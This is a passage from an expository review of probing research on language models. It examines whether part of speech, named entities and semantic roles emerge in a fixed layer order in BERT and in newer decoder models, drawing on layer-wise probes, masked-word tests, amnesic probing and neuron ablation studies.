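Most words are easy. De Vries and colleagues trained 26 single-layer part-of-speech probes, one for each layer of each model including layer 0, and all 26 were right on 85% of the test words. The differences between layers come from the remaining 1,720 words, and there the profile depended on the word class:

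- For closed classes, which rarely gain new members, such as determiners and pronouns, scores rose over the first six layers and then mostly held steady.
- Nouns and proper nouns reached good scores early, while verbs went on improving for several more layers.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

The probes' label for a single word could also change from right to wrong and back across layers. The Dutch word "maar" can be a conjunction ("but") or an adverb ("only"). In a phrase about "the free but responsible man", the BERTje probes wrongly labelled it an adverb at layers 4, 5 and 10 and got it right at the others. They labelled the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, perhaps because its meaning is close to a name's. De Vries and colleagues suggest that BERT's last layers have to turn general categories back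 into specific words, which makes the categories harder to detect.

The accuracy of the named-entity probes varied even less between layers, from 97.9% to 99.1%, and much of it came from labeling ordinary words as not being names. Any attempt to place entities at a particular layer therefore depends on about one example in a hundred.

### Semantic roles under three labelling schemes

Where semantic roles fall in the order depends partly on which of several linguistic schemes defines them. In "Ann bought a car", PropBank labels Ann as Arg0, a numbered role that usually marks the agent. VerbNet labels her Agent, one of about 30 roles that it uses for all verbs. FrameNet groups words by the kind of situation they describe, and labels her Buyer, a role specific to buying.

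Kuznetsov and Gurevych (*A Matter of Framing*, 2020) compared the three schemes on multilingual BERT, in English and German. Within each language they used the same sentences for all three schemes, so only the labels differed. They also gave the probe separate mixing weights for the verb and for the word that fills the role, whereas Tenney and colleagues had used one set for both.

The probes drew mostly on the same layers as a probe for grammatical dependencies for the word that fills the role, whatever the scheme. The layers they used for the verb depended on the scheme. The English PropBank probe used the same layers as the dependency probe. The VerbNet and FrameNet probes used lower layers, where the word's identity is easiest to read, though VerbNet's extended somewhat higher. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to the verb's meaning, so their probes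 have to identify the verb.

The results for German PropBank resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet rather than those for English PropBank. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attributed this to the German labels, which had been converted from a FrameNet-style collection, so the numbered roles still followed groups of verbs with similar meanings. The explanation is convincing, but the German probes had only about 5,500 role examples, and their accuracy was between 59% and 73%, compared with 92% to 96% in English.

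Tenney and colleagues used PropBank for English, the semantic-role scheme closest to syntax. Their finding that roles appear around or just after syntax may therefore reflect PropBank as much as BERT. When the roles come from FrameNet instead, a probe for the same sentence takes part of its information from layers below those for syntax.

### The objection to averaging layers

Niu and colleagues also tested how well the eight tasks of Tenney and colleagues fit the pipeline. A task's place in the pipeline correlated very strongly with its expected layer (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005) but weakly with its centre of gravity (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). With eight tasks, chance would often produce a correlation as strong as the second.

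They argue that even the strong correlation is misleading, because layer numbers only rank the layers. The gap between layers 2 and 3 need not equal the gap between layers 20 and 21, so they consider it a mistake to multiply improvements by layer numbers and average them. They compare the expected layer to torque, where a small weight far from the pivot can have as much effect as a large weight close to it.

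An invented example shows the problem. Suppose two features each gain 20 points at layer 1 of a 24-layer model. The first gains nothing more, so its expected layer is 1. The second gains another 0.25 points at each of the other 23 layers:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1(20) + 0.25\,(2 + 3 + \dots + 24)}{20 + 23(0.25)} = \frac{94.75}{25.75} \approx 3.7$$

Both features become readable mainly at layer 1, and nothing notable happens at layer 3 or 4, although the second seems to appear almost three layers after the first.

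The real results have the same shape. The largest single improvement came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. The tasks differ in how evenly the remaining improvement is spread across the layers. Niu and colleagues measured how far each task's improvements were from uniform, and this too correlated strongly with pipeline order (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). Improvements are spread more evenly for tasks late in the pipeline, which pulls their average layer towards the middle of the network.

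They therefore proposed an alternative that fits the data equally well. Surface, syntactic and semantic information might all be present at every layer of BERT, with semantic information spread the most evenly, so no layer would be dedicated to parsing or semantic roles.

The argument about ranks seems too strong. All of BERT's layers have the same design, so the number of layers an example needs is a reasonable count of processing steps, even if some steps change the representation more than others. The point about long tails is more serious, because it means that a feature's expected layer can't be read as its location. But a longer tail still means that more examples of semantic roles than of parts of speech need many steps.

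One of Niu and colleagues' own tests supports this weaker kind of order. They ranked the layers by how much each one improved a task, and compared that ranking with depth, without averaging any layer numbers. A high value means that the larger improvements tend to come early:

| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
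| Semantic roles | 0.333 |

These five values follow the order in Tenney and colleagues' abstract, but coreference (0.428) is out of place and the last few gaps are small. Niu and colleagues had to read the ranks off published charts that showed no numbers. They found that this measure correlated with the pipeline (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), but less strongly than evenness did. They called the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive.

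### Short and long contexts

Another problem is that the tasks use different examples. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) examined the effect of context length, which is the length of the text that a label depends on. For a semantic role, that text includes the verb and the phrase that fills the role. Longer contexts tend to need more layers, just as agreement did when other nouns came between the subject and the verb.

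Differences in the mix of context lengths can reverse a comparison between features. Suppose feature A needs 2 layers for short contexts and 8 for long ones, while feature B needs 3 and 9. B needs more layers in both cases. But if 80% of A's examples are long and only 20% of B's are, the averages are 6.8 for A and 4.2 for B, so A appears to come later. By varying the mix, the researchers could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks in BERT.

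A pronoun and the name it refers to are often far apart in ordinary text, so a coreference test limited to short distances would leave out much of what makes coreference hard. Still, coreference may come late in BERT because it usually spans more text, and a grammar question that spans as much text might come just as late.

The measured order also depends on the type of probe. *Probing via Prompting* replaced the usual classifier with learned prompts for GPT-2 and found semantic roles lowest in the model and parts of speech highest, the reverse of the pipeline order.

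### Layers and tokens together

Tenney and colleagues learned one set of layer weights per task and applied it to every sentence. To see how much sentences differ, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc. It learns which tokens to draw on at each layer and then how much weight to give each layer, and these layer weights can differ between sentences. They ran it on BERT-base with Jawahar and colleagues' ten tasks, using 20 random starting points and 30 rounds of training for each.

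Surface tasks again drew on lower layers, and syntactic and semantic tasks were again hard to tell apart by layer. Kendall's τ between the tasks' preferred layers and their groups (surface, syntactic and semantic) was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. For tense, the preferred layer had a standard deviation of 2.4 layers across sentences. The standard deviation also depended on the starting point. On the swapped-words task, it was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another.

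The preferred tokens were much more stable. The probe drew on the verb or its ending at nearly every layer to predict tense, and on the subject noun to predict the subject's number. In these tasks, token position was a better guide than layer depth to where the information lay.

Tree depth was the exception. For that task, the probe drew on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. A pipeline would handle all of these part-of-speech distinctions in a single stage. But GridLoc did not directly test part-of-speech tagging, named entities or semantic roles, so its results weaken the case for separate levels in general more than the case for the order of those three features.

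### A test without a probe

All of these results depend on a trained probe. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) avoided one by using BERT's ability to fill in missing words. They masked 55,590 tokens in a collection of English web reviews, one at a time. They then fed each layer's hidden states directly into the part of BERT-base that normally predicts a word from the last layer, and checked whether the top prediction was the original word or at least had the same part of speech.

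Guesses with the right part of speech became common in the lower layers and levelled off from the middle layers, with an expected layer of 3.68. Exact matches improved more steadily, with an expected layer of 5.22. The expected layer would have been 6.5 if all 12 layers had contributed equally. In one review, a customer wrote that an agent's knowledge "made us feel secure". When "us" was masked, the guesses at layer 3 already included "him", "me" and "them", but "us" became the top guess only at layer 11.

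This supports the idea that grammatical class becomes available before the specific word. However, part of that order is built into the test, because a guess that matches the word will almost always match its part of speech too, so part-of-speech accuracy tends to be higher at every layer. BERT's output step is also trained on vectors from the last layer. As Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge, a poor guess from layer 3 may mean only that the information is in a form that this step can't use.

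Their breakdown by word class is more informative:

| Word class | Expected layer, part of speech | Expected layer, exact word |
|---|---|---|
| Particle (such as "to" in "to go") | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Determiner | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Preposition | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Pronoun | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Verb | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Noun | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper noun | 6.68 | 8.05 |

Values within part of speech range from 1.80 to 6.68, a wider spread than the difference between the two overall averages. BERT settled on the exact word for determiners at lower layers than it settled on just the class for proper nouns. The number of plausible candidates probably explains much of this, since only a few determiners can fill a blank but thousands of names can.

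The studies disagree on which word classes come first. Nouns and verbs are tied here, nouns come before verbs in the Dutch models, and verbs come before nouns in GridLoc's tree-depth results. These rankings could all be right because the tasks differ, but none of the studies shows a single "part-of-speech layer".

The best-supported part of the proposed order is that part of speech comes before semantic roles. This holds in BERT-large for the expected layer, the centre of gravity and Niu and colleagues' ranking of improvements, at least with PropBank roles. The position of entities is much less certain, because so few names need context and their place relative to syntax changes with the type of parsing and the measure. The results also do not support dividing BERT into syntactic and semantic layers, because most examples of every feature are readable within the first few layers. The order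 reflects how many harder examples remain after those layers.

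## Do newer language models show the same order?

Much of the evidence on layer order comes from BERT, which dates from 2018. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on grammatical knowledge in language models, found that researchers had concentrated on English, on BERT and on easy features such as part of speech. BERT is an encoder, a model that uses the text on both sides of a word. Most current models, including GPT, Llama and Qwen, are decoders, which predict the next word from the text before it. They are also much larger. Those in recent layer studies have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with about 340 million in BERT-large.

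### How next-word prediction could change the order

Tenney and colleagues traced the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs" through BERT. The words "smoked" and "playoffs" both suggest that "toronto" is a team. In a decoder, the vector for "toronto" can draw on "smoked" but not on "playoffs", which comes later, no matter how many layers the model has. The model can still combine the two clues in the vectors for later tokens, but an edge probe for the entity type uses only the vector for "toronto".

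This limits how well the probe can score, and it can also make a feature seem to appear earlier. The expected layer averages over improvements, so it ignores examples that never become readable. Take an invented feature that gains 20 points at layer 1 of an encoder and another 5 at layer 10, where the model resolves the examples that depend on later words:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1(20) + 10(5)}{20 + 5} = 2.8$$

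If a decoder failed on the hard examples but handled all the others identically, it would never gain the last 5 points, and the expected layer would be 1. The feature would seem to appear earlier only because of those failures.

This should affect semantic roles less than entity types, because a role probe uses the vectors of both the verb and the phrase, and the vector of whichever comes later in the sentence can include information about the other.

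The last layers of a decoder also support a different prediction from BERT's. In "The director brought the equipment", BERT's final vector for "director" is used to predict the word in that same position, whereas a decoder's is used to predict the next word, "brought". Information that "director" is a noun is less useful for predicting "brought" than for predicting "director" itself. Features of the current word might therefore fade towards the top of a decoder, and faster than in an encoder.

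### Twenty-five models from BERT to Llama 3.1

In the broadest comparison, *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models' training text ranged from about 200 million to 18 trillion tokens.

The first version of Li and Subramani's paper, from August 2025, covered two properties, word identity and inflection. An expanded version in October 2025, titled *Echoes of BERT*, added eight tasks, including part of speech, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. The version that appeared at a major conference in July 2026, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026), returned to the original main title and the original two properties.

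Only the October version tested the layer-order claim. Li and Subramani reported that in BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, early layers captured parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers captured entities and semantic roles, and later layers captured coreference and relations between nouns. They concluded that the order of the classical pipeline still appears in modern models.

This is the most direct support for the order in newer models, but it only orders three broad bands. Entities and semantic roles share the middle band, so the result doesn't show that entities come before roles. The 2026 version also doesn't include the eight tasks, so only the October version supports the claim.

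The results for the other two properties are more detailed. Word identity here means the lemma, or dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share. Inflection is the grammatical form, such as the past tense that "walked" shares with "jumped". Li and Subramani trained a linear probe for each property at every layer, using text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. These are the approximate accuracies:

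| What the probe predicts | Early layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Word identity, range across models | 80–100% | lower, by amounts that vary |
| Word identity, DeBERTa-v3-large | 90% | 30% |
| Word identity, Turkish | 95% | 25% |
| Word identity, Russian | 80–100% | 60–80% |
| Inflection, English, German, French and Russian | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Inflection, Turkish | 85–92% | 85–92% |

Inflection is the closer of the two to part of speech, and a probe can read it almost equally well at any layer. This roughly matches Niu and colleagues' suggestion that every layer of BERT might contain every kind of information.

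The profile is flat partly because the task is easy. English usually marks the past tense with an ending, and when a model split a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the vector of the last one, which often contains that ending. But when they gave each word a random label, accuracy fell by 40 to 60 percentage points in most languages, so the probes weren't just memorising words. Accuracy for word identity hardly fell, which they attributed partly to the thousands of possible lemmas, many of them rare.

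Word identity fades with depth, as the account of next-word prediction would suggest, but it also fades in encoders. It fell most steeply in DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder, and stayed relatively readable in the deeper layers of Pythia-6.9B, a decoder. DeBERTa-v3 was trained to detect which words in a text had been replaced, so its last layer never had to output the word itself, which may explain the fall. The training task seems to matter, but the division into encoders and decoders doesn't capture all of its effects.

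It is less clear whether word identity disappears from the later layers or only changes form. The August 2025 abstract describes it as increasingly nonlinear, meaning that a small neural network could still recover it where a linear probe could not. In the detailed results, however, Li and Subramani report in one passage that neural probes did better than linear ones in every language, and in another that linear probes did better in every language, by 0.2 to 0.5. The 2026 abstract says only that word identity weakens with depth.

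In probes of OLMo 2 and Pythia at several stages of training, inflection was readable early and stayed that way, while word identity peaked early and then slowly declined. Two models with the same design could therefore have different profiles because one was trained for longer.

They also counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 90% of the variation among a layer's vectors. At the middle layer, BERT-base needed 451, while GPT-2 Small, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed only one. Separate probes still identified inflection well at those layers. But one very large direction could distort a probe's mixing weights whatever that direction represents, so a centre of gravity from Qwen may not be comparable with one from BERT.

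### Parts of speech and names

Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, probed parts of speech in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer decoder. They were mainly interested in further training, so they trained 96 versions of the model on scientific abstracts, news and YouTube comments. For some versions, they added copies of sentences with a noun, verb or adjective replaced by a related word, such as "trainer" for "coach". For the control versions, they repeated the original sentences instead.

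They then trained linear probes at nine layers to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original Llama, in percentage points. The replacements in the right-hand column came from a dictionary.

| Layer | Repeated sentences | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 8 | +0.25 | +0.27 |
| 12 | +1.23 | +1.23 |
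| 16 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| 20 | +0.76 | +0.76 |
| 24 | +1.01 | +1.03 |
| 28 | +1.27 | +1.44 |
| 32 | +1.52 | +1.76 |

Nearly all of the change also occurred in the control versions, so it came from further training rather than from the replaced words. These figures are changes rather than absolute scores, so they show that the profile can shift but not where parts of speech are easiest to read in Llama. In a profile as flat as BERT's for tense, a gain of 1.5 points at the top would be enough to move the best layer.

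All of these versions trained on next-word prediction, and this training made parts of speech more readable at the last layer. If decoders discard the class of the current word to make room for the next one, the effect is too weak to prevent this increase.

The evidence on named entities is thinner. Among these studies of newer models, only *Echoes of BERT* tested entity types.

Names are also harder to probe in decoders, which process each token without access to later ones. At "Washington" in "Washington Post", a decoder hasn't yet processed the word that shows the name refers to a newspaper rather than a person or city. A probe on the first token will therefore miss information that a probe on the last token can find at the same layer. Researchers who compare entity profiles across models need to use the same part of the name, or they may mistake a difference between tokens for one between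 layers.

### Semantic roles at different depths

The most detailed recent work on semantic roles is *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026). They tested whether a decoder learns roles from predicting text alone or only when trained on the task. They trained four small decoders on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested them with questions instead of role labels. Given the question "Who took a walk?" followed by the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park", the probe has to mark where the answer, "The dog", starts and ends. Because the question comes first, the model can use it while processing every word of the sentence.

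They compared three conditions for each model. In the first, the layers kept their random starting weights. In the second, the layers had learned from Wikipedia and stayed frozen. In the third, the researchers trained the whole model on the questions. The scores are F1, based on the overlap between the predicted and correct answers:

| Layers in the model | Random layers | Frozen layers | Whole model trained |
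|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, learning from Wikipedia added 18.6 points over random layers, and training on the task added another 21.1. Predicting text therefore seems to teach a decoder something about semantic roles, but less than half of what it can learn from direct training. These scores aren't comparable with those from edge probing, because Griffiths and Musolesi's probe had to find the phrase, which edge probing supplies.

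The frozen condition was also less strict than in edge probing. Griffiths and Musolesi froze the layers but trained the static embeddings along with the probe, because the input contained a separator between question and sentence that was not used that way in the models' earlier training. The random condition allowed the same training, so the 18.6-point gap is still a fair measure of what the learned layers contribute, though some of that contribution could depend on embeddings that had adapted to the task.

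They ran two checks on whether roles emerge from text alone. In the first, probes on single layers of the untouched models scored between 10 and 26. These probes had only 500 training examples, so their scores should be lower than those in the table. In the second, they trained only the separator's embedding and the probe, and the learned layers made a statistically significant difference in the two larger models. The evidence is therefore reasonable for those two models and weaker for the smaller ones.

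In these models, where semantic roles appeared depended on what the researchers measured. Neurons that responded selectively to agents, locations or manner were concentrated in the first two layers, although disabling them had mixed effects. Groups of neurons for different roles generally became more separate with depth. Training on the questions changed the deepest layers most and left the early ones largely stable, so a layer-by-layer profile of a model trained on roles would be a poor guide to where the original model represented them.

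Griffiths and Musolesi also examined existing decoders and found larger differences. The best layer for semantic roles was at 92% and 71% of the model's depth in two GPT-2 models, but at 17%, 33% and 42% in three Pythia models. All five are decoders with 70 to 410 million parameters, so neither next-word prediction nor a large difference in size can explain the gap. The two families differ in their training text and in how they represent word position, among other things, and five models are too few to show which of these differences matters.

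These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed place for semantic roles. The best layer was not in the middle of any of the GPT-2 models, and it came closest to the middle in a Pythia model, at a depth of 42%. The five depths average 51%, but this middle position does not describe any of the individual models.

The layer-order claim could still hold despite this variation, because it concerns the order of features within one model. Semantic roles could come at 92% of the depth in one model and 17% in another, and still come after parts of speech in both. Testing this would require probes for both features in the same models. In a small model, though, few layers lie below 17% of the depth, which leaves little room for parts of speech and syntax to come first.

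The result for GPT-2 also conflicts with earlier work on the same family. *Probing via Prompting* placed semantic roles lowest in GPT-2, while Griffiths and Musolesi found them easiest to read in the upper part. *Probing via Prompting* used learned prompts and labelled spans, whereas Griffiths and Musolesi used questions and answers. The best layer seems to depend on what the model is asked as well as on the model itself.

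### Word meaning in larger models

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested five encoders, including BERT-large, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The decoders are the newest and largest in these comparisons. The study's probes predicted 58 properties of words that psychologists have measured, mostly by asking people for ratings or timing their responses. The properties include how common a word is, how concrete it is, how early people learn it and how pleasant it seems.

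They summarised each property by a centre of mass. If $d_\ell$ is how much more readable the property is at layer $\ell$ than at its least readable layer, and $L$ is the number of layers, then

$$\text{centre of mass} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (\ell/L)\, d_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell}$$

A value of 0.25 means the property is concentrated around a quarter of the way up the layers. Dividing by $L$ allows comparison between BERT's 24 layers and Qwen3's 64. Unlike the expected layer, this measure doesn't depend on what each layer adds to the ones below.

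Properties of the word itself, such as frequency, appeared in earlier layers than emotional, social and sensory ones. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that word identity is easiest to read from early layers, because a probe that can identify a word can also learn how common it is.

The order was similar across models, but the degree of similarity depended on the type of model. The rank correlation of the 58 positions was above 0.70 between some pairs of the same type. For all pairs, Tikhomirova and Wulff report only that it was above 0.30, and a correlation near 0.30 would be a loose resemblance. None of the properties is a part of speech, an entity type or a semantic role, so the study supports a general shift from word to meaning more than the specific order found in BERT.

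A property's position in the network also depended on how the researchers presented the word. They tried it alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging the resulting vectors. Words on their own gave sharper and later peaks. With context, the profiles became much flatter, and the probes kept 80% to 90% of their best performance over large parts of the network. Presentation changed the results about as much as the choice of model did, so some disagreements between layer studies may come from differences in input rather than in the models.

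The results for the last layers fit the idea that decoders use them to prepare the next word. If the best layers were spread evenly, 20% of them would fall in the last fifth of the network. Tikhomirova and Wulff found 0.86% there in decoders and 7.41% in encoders. These figures use selectivity, the probe's score minus its score on shuffled ratings. Without that subtraction, the share stayed low in decoders, at 0.52%, but was 29.66% in encoders, so the encoder figure depends heavily on the control.

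Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the final layers transform information to suit the model's output, which makes it harder for a linear probe to read. This is plausible, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of next-word prediction. The decoders were at least 24 times larger than the encoders, and the models also differed in their later training. Two of the encoders, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, are designed to output vectors that represent the meaning of a text, which encourages meaning to stay readable in the final layers. A cleaner test would be to train an encoder and a decoder of the same size on the same text, then probe both for parts of speech, entities and roles.

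## Do models use the features that probes find?

A good probe score doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the feature. Researchers test this by changing something inside the model and checking whether its output changes. Many of these experiments are ablations, which remove or disable part of the model or its vectors.

### A feature that is readable but idle

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a feature that is useless for a network's task. They trained small networks, simpler than transformers, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes of these networks could still tell past from present in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes of networks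 trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data scored 80% to 83%.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial static embeddings, which already reflected tense. When networks started from random embeddings, the probes' accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, even with the full mixed-tense data. A layer of BERT could likewise merely inherit part-of-speech information from the word embeddings below it.

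### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT-base needs features such as part of speech to predict words. For part of speech, the method works like this:

1. Run text through BERT and take the last layer's hidden states, which hold 768 numbers each.
2. Train a linear probe to predict parts of speech. Its weights define directions in the vector space, one for each class.
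3. Project those directions out of every vector.
4. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until it does hardly better than always guessing the most common tag.
5. Feed the cleaned vectors into BERT's word-prediction step and count how often the top guess is still right.

For a single direction $w$, the projection in step 3 is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), removing the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves (0, 4). The rest of the vector is unchanged, but a linear probe can no longer use the direction $w$.

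Removing any 500 directions from a model's 768-number vector is likely to hurt its predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly because each word was visible in the input.

| Feature removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Same number of random directions |
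|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a feature harmed the model's performance (absolute rank correlation about 0.09, p = 0.87). Phrase boundaries were easier to decode than dependencies, but removing phrase boundaries did no harm, so the model does not seem to use them at the last layer.

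Six features are too few to rule out a correlation, though, and the number of directions removed varied widely between features. The features rank in the same order by damage as by number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that this makes it hard to say which feature matters more.

When BERT had to infer masked words from context, removing the 12 tags mostly affected grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a". This is likely because the number of words that could fill the blank differs between word types, as in Aoyama and Schneider's test with masked words.

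### A more precise removal

The 2020 figures exaggerate how much BERT depends on parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and had to remove 765 directions to erase the 45 tags. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but it fell further, to 4.9%, when they removed 765 random directions. Their rerun of the original method therefore gave no evidence that the tags mattered.

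They then tried two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection uses the difference between the average vector of a class and the average of all the others. LEACE is a more elaborate method with a mathematical guarantee that no linear information about the classes remains. These are the word-prediction accuracies, from a starting point of 94.1%:

| Feature removed | Mean projection | LEACE | Random directions |
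|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 79.5 | 86.8 | 93.7–94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 65.4 | 71.0 | 93.9–94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 86.9 | 90.2 | 94.0–94.1 |

Random removal now did almost nothing, so the drop in accuracy came from losing part of speech. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels and retrained the prediction step, accuracy returned to about 97%. This is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech to predict words, but removing it lowers accuracy by 23 to 29 points rather than 82.

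The retest left out named entities because the original data were unavailable. The older result for entities is still fairly credible, since removing random directions lowered the score by only 1.4 points, while removing the entity directions lowered it by 10.9. All of these methods remove only information that a linear probe can detect, so BERT may still have access to the same information in another form.

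### Where removal does the most damage

Elazar and colleagues also removed features from one layer at a time and then ran the later layers on what remained. When the words were visible, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags caused the largest loss, 41 points, at layer 11 of 12. The loss from removing named entities also peaked at layer 11, at 31 points. Probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, so their accuracy did not predict the part-of-speech peak at layer 11. When the words were masked, removing part of speech had the largest effect around layer 3 and again at layer 12, and removing named entities had the largest effect at layer 4.

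The results for masked words are compatible with part of speech coming first, though by only one layer, while the results for visible words are not. A small loss after removing part-of-speech information from an early layer doesn't prove that the model wasn't using it there, because later layers can rebuild it. When the words were visible, probes on later layers recovered the tags to within 6 to 13 points of normal after removal from any of the first seven layers, but fell 17 to 46 points short after removal from higher layers. A visible word gives BERT plenty of information from which to rebuild its part of speech. Information removed from early layers was harder to rebuild when the words were masked, and after removal at layer 2, no probe on a later layer got above about 42%.

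### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models rely on the syntax that probes find, models with better probe scores might also be better at grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.1 and RoBERTa. Of its three linear probes for dependencies, two estimate how far apart words are in a sentence's grammatical tree, and the third picks the word that each word depends on.

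They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model succeeds if it gives that sentence the higher probability. The probe scores explained almost none of the differences between models. The adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for chance fits and can fall below zero, was 0.049, 0.035 and −0.033 for the three probes, and none of the relationships was statistically significant.

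Only two of the syntactic probes significantly predicted accuracy on any of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, and both did so only for the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms despite being trained to recover similarity in word meaning rather than syntax.

The match was also poor within individual models. For four of the hardest test sets, the researchers checked whether one probe found the grammatical link that determines which sentence in a pair is correct, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the four, for most models, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, on 40% to 60% of sentences, about as often as two coin tosses would differ. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models whose whole-sentence probe scores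 were significantly higher on the pairs they got right.

Agarwal and colleagues' results show that a high score on a syntactic probe is poor evidence that a model handles grammar well. The results don't show that models make no use of syntax, because the study did not intervene in the models. A model may use grammatical structure that differs from the linguists' trees on which the probes were trained.

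Part of the gap may come from how researchers fit probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that regression probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can decode a variable along directions that the network doesn't use. When the researchers chose the penalty whose probe direction best changed the output, the probes mostly matched directions that the network used.

### Neurons that respond to agents

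Griffiths and Musolesi, whose probes found semantic roles at very different depths in GPT-2 and Pythia, also tried disabling neurons. They looked for the main patterns of variation in each layer's neurons, kept the patterns that differed between roles, and selected up to 20 neurons per layer that contributed most to them. They then set the agent-selective neurons to zero and measured F1 on questions whose answer is an agent. The table shows the change in points, with the standard deviation over five runs:

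| Model | Agent neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |

Disabling the neurons clearly impaired the smallest Pythia model but had no detectable effect on the largest. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models distribute roles over more of the network, so that no small group of neurons is essential. Another possible explanation is that the selected neurons in the larger models varied with the role, but the models did not use them to identify it.

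Griffiths and Musolesi disabled whole attention and feed-forward blocks one at a time in their own four models and the two GPT-2 models. The number of blocks that accounted for 80% of the total effect on agents rose from 2.3 of 4 in the smallest model to 21.3 of 48 in the largest. As a share of all blocks, this number fell from 58% to 44%, so the effect became slightly more concentrated relative to model size.

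Model size also doesn't explain the neuron results well. GPT-2 Small is closer in size to Pythia-160M than to Pythia-70M, but its loss was the largest. For neurons selective for time phrases, the loss in GPT-2 instead increased with model size, from 0.5 points in the small model to 3.9 in the medium one.

Studies that select a model's parts by their estimated effect on its output have found small circuits. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, traced 89% to 92% of the effect of semantic roles to circuits of 28 nodes. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1B chooses "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They found that 18 neurons and one attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, carried most of the signal. Agreement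 is not a semantic role, but Pythia-1B is more than twice the size of Pythia-410M, so a larger model does not necessarily distribute grammatical processing across many parts.

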